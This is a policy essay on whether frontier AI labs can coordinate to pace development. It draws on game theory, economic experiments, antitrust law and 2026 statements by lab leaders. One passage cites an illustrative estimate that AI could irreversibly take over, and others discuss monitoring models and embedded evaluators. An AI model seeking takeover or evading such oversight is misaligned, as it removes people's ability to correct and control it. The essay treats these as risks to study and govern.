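In January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke in Davos about the arrival of AGI. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society, but "would require some coordination". Amodei wished for the five to ten years that Hassabis expected to have. When the moderator said that Amodei could slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

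This is better evidence than two separate interviews would be, because each man heard the other express the wish in front of an audience. Both also understood the problem, and Hassabis said that safety becomes much harder to ensure when projects race each other. But neither said what the other would have to do first. Amodei's confidence in Hassabis was also not enough for him, because he thought the unwilling party was a third one, in China. Similarly, in the three-lab example, A and B had recognised each other but were both racing because of C.

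Hassabis made the condition more specific in July. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he proposed a standards body modelled on the industry-funded regulator that polices Wall Street. Labs would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing its tests could later become compulsory. If the tests uncovered major risks, Semafor reported, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown. The proposal did not specify how severe the risks would have to be or how much the labs would then slow down.

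Hassabis also said that the other major lab leaders agreed with him in broad terms. He had briefed them before going public, so he knew more about their views than an outsider could. But he was also trying to build support for his plan, which gave him a reason to describe their reaction generously. A leader can also favour a watchdog without being willing to stop when it raises an alarm.

In the same month, employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures in late July, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* later reported more than 1,200. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated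 AI development, but did not ask for a pause.

The signers agreed that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone, which is evidence that they understood the situation, but they disagreed about restraint itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that labs must coordinate to survive, because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Someone could therefore have signed whether they were ready to slow down tomorrow or suspected that slowing down would do harm.

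John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Employees who are privately worried can make their worry common knowledge by signing a public list. Such a list might have helped the people in Barnes's dictatorship, who misjudged one another's motives. The employees made it public that many of them wanted the option of slowing down, but they could not show that any company would use it.

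### The endorsements of September

On 12 September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. The rest of his plan called for common limits among labs in democratic countries and then a global agreement, both of which depended on other people.

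Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, replied "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details "need working through".

Altman also made a definite promise. According to the Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that a lab can move a rival by going first. But a lab gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so the promise doesn't show that OpenAI would also have matched a pause. Musk and Hassabis committed to nothing in their replies, and a leader who intended to race regardless could have written either one.

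A rough calculation shows how little such an endorsement should change a rival's mind. Suppose a lab puts the chance that a rival is willing at 0.3. If 95 per cent of willing labs would endorse pacing in public, but so would 80 per cent of unwilling ones, then an endorsement raises the chance only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34.

Now suppose the rival makes a sacrifice that half of willing labs would make, but only 5 per cent of unwilling ones. The chance that it is willing rises to about 0.81. On these invented figures, such sacrifices by rivals would raise a lab's estimate above the threshold of about 0.47 for team reasoners who cannot identify one another, but endorsements would not.

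David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a test of this kind on the same day. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls were a bid for regulatory capture. The test is too strict, because a lab that would restrain itself if others did may reasonably refuse to do so alone. But Sacks was right that a lab's statements of approval can't prove that it is willing to restrain itself.

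Mark Zuckerberg did not join in. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model. A lab can be cautious without being a cooperator, so other labs planning a joint slowdown should treat Meta's conduct as given, at least until Zuckerberg changes his mind. His dissent is also easier to believe than the endorsements, because he had little to gain from pretending to be less willing. If he thinks each lab's own testing is enough, he may disagree with Amodei more about the facts than about which outcomes are good, and a serious accident might persuade him.

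### The White House Accord

Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists the accord's four voluntary commitments. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team oversee this work, have an outside party assess it, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports. None of the four concerns the pace of development. A leader who doubted the need for a slowdown and one who had just called for one could both sign, so a signature does not show which labs are willing to slow down.

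AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece critical of the companies, notes that the text contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. The signatories later added some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders can check in January whether a company has an auditor. Judging what the auditor should examine will be harder, because the companies have promised to monitor "critical areas" and nobody has yet fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

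The accord may matter more because the companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Amodei has said that labs could breach antitrust law by coordinating their pace and that the government would have to issue a narrow waiver. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the rate at which their products improve. A lab that tells its rivals "we will slow down if you do" therefore takes a legal risk, and a lab that keeps its offers vague may be willing to slow down but avoiding that risk. If the accord works as a waiver in practice, the labs will have less excuse to be vague.

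### What the labs did on their own

At the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both described steps they had taken without waiting for their rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any security incident, and that the company would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. It has continued smaller research projects during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

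In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They also decided to publish how its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. They consider this information commercially sensitive, so publishing it is a small sacrifice that a lab might make to help its rivals judge its progress.

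Acts like these are stronger evidence than endorsements, but rivals have trouble checking them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its October stock market prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Rivals may learn more from such a filing than from an essay. The author also notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November, so the delay had not yet interrupted its sales.

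The labs' motives are also uncertain. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and to protect their weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the models. OpenAI used its pause for safety and security work. A company might do either for its own reasons, in which case it would not be cooperating in Regan's sense. Other labs can still respond to its restraint while it lasts, but they have no assurance that it will continue once those reasons lapse.

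| Kind of evidence | Examples from 2026 | What a rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional act | Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's September pause | The lab will bear some cost, perhaps for its own reasons |
| Conditional promise | Altman's openness to slowing alongside other leading labs, Anthropic's expectation that it would join a verified slowdown | The lab may join if it can tell that the others have started |
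| General approval | Musk's and Hassabis's replies to Amodei, signatures on the employees' statement | The person accepts that there is a problem |
| Refusal | Zuckerberg's remarks on an industry-wide slowdown | The lab will not join for now, though it may be cautious alone |

### When everyone waits for someone else

Labs can all sincerely promise to restrain themselves if others do, and still all keep racing. Each lab has a threshold, the number of other labs it must see restraining themselves before it will. Suppose A needs none, B needs one and C needs two. A restrains itself first, B follows and C joins them, for a value of 10. If A also needs one, no lab goes first, and the value stays at 5. The sociologist Mark Granovetter pointed out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that two crowds whose members have almost the same dispositions can behave completely differently.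 Likewise, an observer who sees every lab racing cannot infer that none is willing to stop.

A lab might also know all about a rival's six-week delay but not regard it as restraint, and would then say that its own condition remained unmet. The labs may be waiting for different events. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination will need government support, while Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

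Setting a date solves the problem of who goes first. Suppose each of the three labs promises to stop a certain kind of training on 1 March if at least one other lab has made the same promise by 1 February. No lab then has to wait for another to stop first. The promise must also define what counts as stopping, or each lab could use its own definition.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of trigger, in which labs would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other tests, and basing the first safety test on how well people can monitor a model. Perplexity figures would be comparable only if labs measured them on the same text. Altman called his proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people a "high-level idea" and said the details will matter a lot, in the post that accompanied the essay,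 quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A rule triggered by a capability threshold stops the leading lab first. That lab then restrains alone until its rivals reach the threshold and stop too, which may take only a few months if Amodei is right about how close the companies are. If the rivals don't stop, the leader has given up its position. A rule triggered by a date stops every lab at once, regardless of how dangerous their models are by then.

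Outside evaluators make it less risky to rely on a promise. Suppose C will race, and B has promised to restrain for a year if A does. If A declines, all three race, for a value of 5. If A accepts and B keeps its word, the value is 7. If B secretly races, A restrains alone and the value is 2. With *p* as the chance that B keeps its word, A should accept when

7*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5,

which requires *p* to be above 0.6. Now suppose that an evaluator inside B would report any cheating after a month, and that A would then start racing again. If the harm builds up evenly over the year, A's mistake costs a twelfth of 3 units, or 0.25, and the value is 4.75 instead of 2. A should then accept when *p* is above about 0.11. The evaluator does not have to make B more honest to have this effect, and A does not have to see B's methods.

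The calculation assumes that the evaluator sees enough to detect cheating and is allowed to tell A about it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators also have no pacing commitment to check until a lab makes one.

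### How people behave in similar games

In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr studied conditional cooperation in the laboratory by putting 44 students into groups of four and giving each student 20 tokens. A student could keep a token or put it into a joint project that paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Each token contributed therefore produced 1.6 tokens for the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Each student chose a fixed contribution and also filled in a table of how much he or she would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters applied the table of one randomly chosen member in each group, so the answers could affect what people earned.

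About half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and about 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2010) found 55 per cent conditional cooperators and 23 per cent free riders among 140 people. *Conditional Cooperation: Review and Refinement* (Thöni and Volk, 2018), a review of replications, puts the shares at roughly 60 and 20 per cent.

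If labs resembled these people, a plan that needed every lab to cooperate would often fail. With three labs and free riders at 20 to 30 per cent, there is a 49 to 66 per cent chance that at least one lab is a free rider. The typical conditional cooperator also gave a little less than the others, and Fischbacher and Gächter found that this helps to explain why contributions fall when people play repeatedly. For example, if everyone starts by giving 20 tokens and then gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions drop below 7 tokens after five more rounds. Labs that each almost match their rivals' caution could gradually return to racing in the same way.

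Those students were tempted to free ride, but John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990) that large groups can fail to coordinate even without that temptation. In groups of 14 to 16, each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned an amount that depended on that number and the lowest number in the group. Everyone earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. All the students wanted the same outcome, but each needed every other member to aim for it.

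In the first round, 31 per cent of the 107 students chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth, 72 per cent chose 1, and the lowest number in all seven groups was 1. Most students had not started out pessimistic, but they lowered their numbers after seeing the lowest choice in each round. When the experimenters put students in fixed pairs, most pairs reached the best outcome. This gives some hope for an industry with a handful of frontier labs, but it suggests that each additional lab makes joint restraint more fragile if safety depends on the least careful one.

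Communication can help a great deal. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper et al., 1992) reports an experiment in which pairs of players each chose between a safe option, worth 800 points whatever the other did, and a risky option, worth 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise. Without messages, 97 per cent of pairs in the later rounds both chose the safe option, and none both chose the risky one. When one player could first announce a non-binding choice, 53 per cent of pairs both chose the risky option, and when both players could, 91 per cent did. So it may be worth labs telling each other that they will show restraint if the others do, even when nobody can enforce it.

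The labs' announcements should carry less weight than the students' did. A player who intended to take the safe 800 points gained nothing by persuading the other to take the risk. But a lab that intends to race may gain a great deal if its rivals hold back, as in the earlier examples with a bonus for pulling ahead. That would give it a reason to say it is willing to hold back too.

The students also knew exactly what each outcome would pay, while labs disagree about the risk and cannot easily observe each other's choices. The students played for small sums and had no shareholders. Firms are also not a random sample of people, since the market may favour those that race. Groups also behave differently from individuals. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) reviewed experiments in which groups competed more than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. But *Efficiency Gains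 from Team-Based Coordination* (Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter, 2010) found that teams of three coordinated better than individuals in games where all wanted the same outcome. The percentages from the student experiments are therefore poor estimates for labs. The ways cooperation failed are more useful, because they depend on the structure of the game as well as on who plays it.

### Staff as the cooperators

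Regan's theory applies to any agents who can act, so individual researchers could be cooperators as well as companies. Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, while Zuckerberg doubted that the industry needed to slow down. Willing researchers at different labs could form a group of cooperators even if some of their employers were unwilling, but they would have to take those employers' conduct as given.

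*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, proposes a pledge for employees of frontier labs. Each signer would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of each frontier lab signed too. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The first step would be a survey to find out whether employees would accept any version of the pledge and what would put them off.

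If enough researchers were willing, a secure website would collect their pledges and verify where each person worked. It would keep the names confidential until the pledge took effect, but publish the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs. This design deals with several problems that the companies have left open. The number *N* fixes exactly when everyone has to act, nobody walks out alone, and researchers can see from the running totals how many colleagues share their willingness. Unlike a signature on an open letter, the pledge commits the signer to a sacrifice. But while high totals could encourage people, low ones could discourage them.

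Requiring *N* signers at every lab makes the pledge as fragile as the students' number game. The author's provisional list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, there would be only a 21 per cent chance that all seven would. If five labs were enough, the pledge would have about an 85 per cent chance of taking effect, but researchers at up to two labs might carry on while the others stopped. The author asks whether a version without the Chinese labs would be worthwhile.

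Signing the pledge carries large personal risks. Signers could lose their jobs, and those on some US work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny. The author also has no way to verify where people work without some risk of alerting their employers. Because of these risks, a signature is strong evidence of willingness, but many willing people may not sign, so a low total would not show that few researchers wanted to slow down.

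Even a pledge that took effect might not slow the labs much. One reader of the proposal objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that most people think labs still need their researchers, but agreed that the time when a walkout could have a major effect may be ending. As labs automate more of their research, employees waiting for enough colleagues to sign will lose some of their leverage.

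## What restraint by only some labs would achieve

Willing labs that have found one another still have to work out whether there are enough of them for restraint to produce a better outcome than racing. In the three-lab example, under Regan's theory, A and B should restrain themselves while C races, because the outcome is then worth 7 instead of 5. If restraint by two labs were worth only 4 and the other values stayed the same, A and B should race, even though each knows that the other is willing and both would much prefer the outcome worth 10.

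Best responders can get trapped in harmful restraint as well as in a race. Suppose A and B are restraining and C is certain to race. If either A or B switched to racing alone, the value would fall from 4 to 2, so neither would switch, even though switching together would raise it to 5.

Restraint by a group is *worthwhile* if it leads to a better outcome than restraint by nobody, given what the labs outside the group would do. The smallest worthwhile group has two members in the original example and three in the changed one. A conditional pledge should take effect only when that many labs have signed. In the changed example, restraint by two labs is worth 4. If each lab is independently willing with a probability of 0.5, a pledge that takes effect at the second signature has an expected value of 5.25, while one that waits for the third has 5.625.

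Real labs differ, so to judge what its restraint would achieve, a group needs to know which labs have joined as well as how many. Restraint by two leading labs could achieve more than restraint by five that trail them. The group also needs to know how soon the labs outside it could catch up.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Earlier estimates of how far outside developers trail were mostly lower. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the lag at about four months in May 2026, and in July the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two models on cyber tasks.

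These figures measure how long followers take to match what a leader has already done, and followers might not keep up that speed with nobody ahead of them. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in his commentary on the November essay that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier itself. Chinese companies can *distil* American models by training their own models on the American models' outputs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

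The leaders also have an advantage in computing power. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although sources define a data centre differently and the number of buildings is a rough guide to computing power. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced semiconductors, and that the Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on a type of machine needed to make them. An outsider that wanted to overtake a group of restrained labs would need many more chips, and a few companies and governments could refuse to supply them.

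Bauschard objects that a "lead in AI" is too vague to guide policy, because one country can have the best model while another has better robots or uses AI in more factories. For labs considering restraint, the relevant lag is how far outsiders are behind in the capability the labs want to delay. If labs hold back a model because it could carry out serious cyberattacks, they need to know when an outsider could build one that does the same, and the mathematics scores of the outsider's models may be a poor guide to that.

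### How long a lead lasts

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that AI development in democracies can slow only by the length of the American lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose that a coalition of labs working at full speed would reach a dangerous capability in month 12, and that outsiders would reach it in month 18 whatever the coalition did.

| Coalition's delay | Coalition reaches the capability | Outsiders reach it | Extra time before anyone has it |
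|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| 3 months | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| 6 months | Month 18 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| 12 months | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months |

A three-month delay gives the coalition more time for safety work and still leaves it ahead. A twelve-month delay postpones the danger no longer than a six-month delay would, and it lets the outsiders lead for half a year. It could still be worthwhile if the outsiders were careful, or if the coalition used the time to build defences. But the argument that restraint by a single lab lets less careful developers take the lead would then apply to the whole coalition.

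The same limit applies to a steady slowdown. If outsiders continue at full speed, a six-month lead lasts 30 months when the coalition works at 80 per cent of full speed, 12 months when it works at half speed, and 6 months when it stops. If outsiders slow down half as much as the coalition because they have less to copy, a coalition working at half speed keeps its lead for 24 months instead of 12.

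Restraint by all the American labs together is easier to justify than the same restraint by one of them, because a delay may use up little of the group's lead over China but much of one lab's lead over the others. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Not all of its rivals have waited. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

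AI Futures Project gives an example of what the American labs might achieve without China. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 per cent chance that it irreversibly takes over. Limits on the risk that each American company may run reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead. The numbers are only illustrative, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. On these numbers, restraint by the American labs alone would be clearly worthwhile but would still leave an appalling risk.

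A coalition can also try to widen its lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than the coalition slows itself.

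Export controls might also make China less willing to join the group. Bauschard cites a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race in which the weaker side stops sprinting because it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not because it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents could do more than export controls to persuade China to join.

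### How many parties each measure needs

The three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* need groups of different sizes, and Amodei says that they need not happen strictly in order. One lab can do some good by admitting embedded evaluators, who may find problems that its own staff missed. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight suggests that this could take the form of checkpoints. For instance, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer continued. Labs could also limit the computing power they use for training.

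The second step requires the participation of every lab that could overtake the others during the slowdown. The leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, so any one of them could undo a slowdown of that length. This is a strong reason for legislation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulation is the most effective method because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

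The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, mainly China's. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei describes four levels of agreement, starting with the most feasible.

A **ban on narrow dangerous uses**, such as helping someone make biological weapons, can do some good even if only one lab adopts it. If only lab A's model is capable enough to help, A's refusal prevents that harm until another developer catches up. After that, the ban must cover every developer with a capable model, because a terrorist needs only one that hasn't joined. That includes developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ban is still the easiest agreement to reach, because the participants give up almost nothing they want.

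**Testing before release** also helps when only one lab does it, since each lab can find dangers in its own models. The lab loses little if the tests take less time than its lead over its nearest rival. A common standard would keep a less careful rival from winning customers by skipping the tests, but only if that rival joined.

A **speed limit on self-improvement** would restrict how fast AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody watching a data centre from outside can tell whether it is building a better model or giving people cooking advice. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere similarly left out underground tests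 because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The smallest group for a speed limit must therefore consist of labs that can check one another. Embedded evaluators might make that possible among American labs long before anyone could check a lab in China.

Whether those labs would be enough without China depends on how strict the limit is. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, well within a six-month lead, but six waits of 60 to 90 days would total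 12 to 18 months, enough to use up the whole lead that Amodei describes. The real delay would be shorter, because labs could continue research with older models during each wait. But a limit strict enough to satisfy Häggström would probably need China's participation, or a provision for relaxing it if China came close to catching up.

A **general pause** needs the most participants because those who stop lose their lead fastest. It would have to include everyone who could reach the frontier before it ended. Anthropic's own conditions, quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), include well-resourced labs "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions". Governments have shown little interest in anything this ambitious. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that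 China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but it would not commit either side to slow down.

The next table applies three of these measures to the three-lab example. The values are again invented, and any lab that does not take part races.

| Labs that take part | Testing before release | Speed limit | Pause |
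|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 8 | 10 |

Testing is worthwhile for even one lab, while a speed limit needs at least two labs and a pause at least three. If the labs can adopt only one measure, a single willing lab should test its models, two should agree on a speed limit, and three should pause. So when a two-lab pause is worth 4, A and B should race only if pausing and racing are their only options. Regan asks cooperators to find the best joint pattern available to them, and a milder form of restraint will often be better than pausing or racing.

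Amodei would dispute the 10 in the last row. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on who takes part in the pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. If it would not, the value of a pause by three labs might be 7 rather than 10, and all three should choose the speed limit instead.

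### What antitrust law allows

American law treats a lab that slows down alone differently from labs that agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so it does not stop a lab from delaying its own model. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

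A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not customers. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow a federal decision not to act against the labs.

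The legal risk depends on how firmly the labs commit themselves. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told of the failure and pause work on similar models until the developers had dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. A formal agreement is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they are also good evidence that the labs have made an agreement.

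Existing exemptions protect only some of what the labs might do together. Felstead explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 cybersecurity law allows companies to share information about threats. Labs could probably use these protections for some joint safety research and some warnings about attacks, but not for an agreement to limit the pace of development. They could also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance. A law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy and the law would also bind unwilling labs.

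The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about measures that one lab can usefully adopt alone, such as admitting evaluators, testing its models or delaying a release. But with the values above, a speed limit does harm unless at least two labs adopt it. Antitrust law therefore obstructs labs most when they most need assurance about their rivals. Regan's cooperators do not need an agreement, so two labs could each slow down after independently judging that the other would. But they would be taking a large risk without exchanging commitments or checking each other's work.

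In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" but accept that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions to prevent its use as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Whether pacing would create a cartel

Companies that agree to produce less, supposedly for the public's benefit, may be acting in their own interest. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leading labs cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken, while expensive rules kept new companies out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Gomez wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies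 must not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times).

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). In a post archived by The Code, he gives the example of a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and says Anthropic would prefer to pace only the very best models, without constraining developers that are catching up. Such a rule would reduce the leaders' advantage, which a cartel would not usually want. But it would also protect them from being overtaken, since a challenger that reached the frontier would come under the same limit. The exemption has to end at the frontier, or the slowdown would produce a new leader that was free to race.

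Regan's test uses the impartial value of outcomes, so higher prices and lost competition count against a pattern of restraint even if the cooperators profit from them. Suppose restraint by A and B is worth 7, but their agreement also shuts out newcomers and raises prices, harming the public by 3. The outcome is then worth 4, so a full race would be better. If the harm were only 1, the outcome would be worth 6, which is better than a race. The agreement would still fail Regan's test if A and B could restrain without shutting anyone out, because they could then produce an outcome worth 7.

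The objection is harder to answer when the labs themselves estimate these costs. A lab that profits from a restriction has a reason to think that safety requires it, and even an honest lab may not notice this bias. An outside body could check whether each part of an agreement reduces the danger. A limit on self-improvement might pass, while a minimum price or a restriction on small models would be hard to defend. But regulators also have their own interests. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complaining that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials.

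Evaluators can serve either a cartel or the public, depending on what they check and whom they answer to. The American Conservative compares them to the published railway rates that once let cartel members catch anyone who secretly cut prices. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas a lab invites its own evaluators, signs their contracts and keeps a narrow power to redact their findings. Evaluators who worked for a public body could verify that labs were keeping to a speed limit and also tell the public if the labs were using it to keep competitors out.
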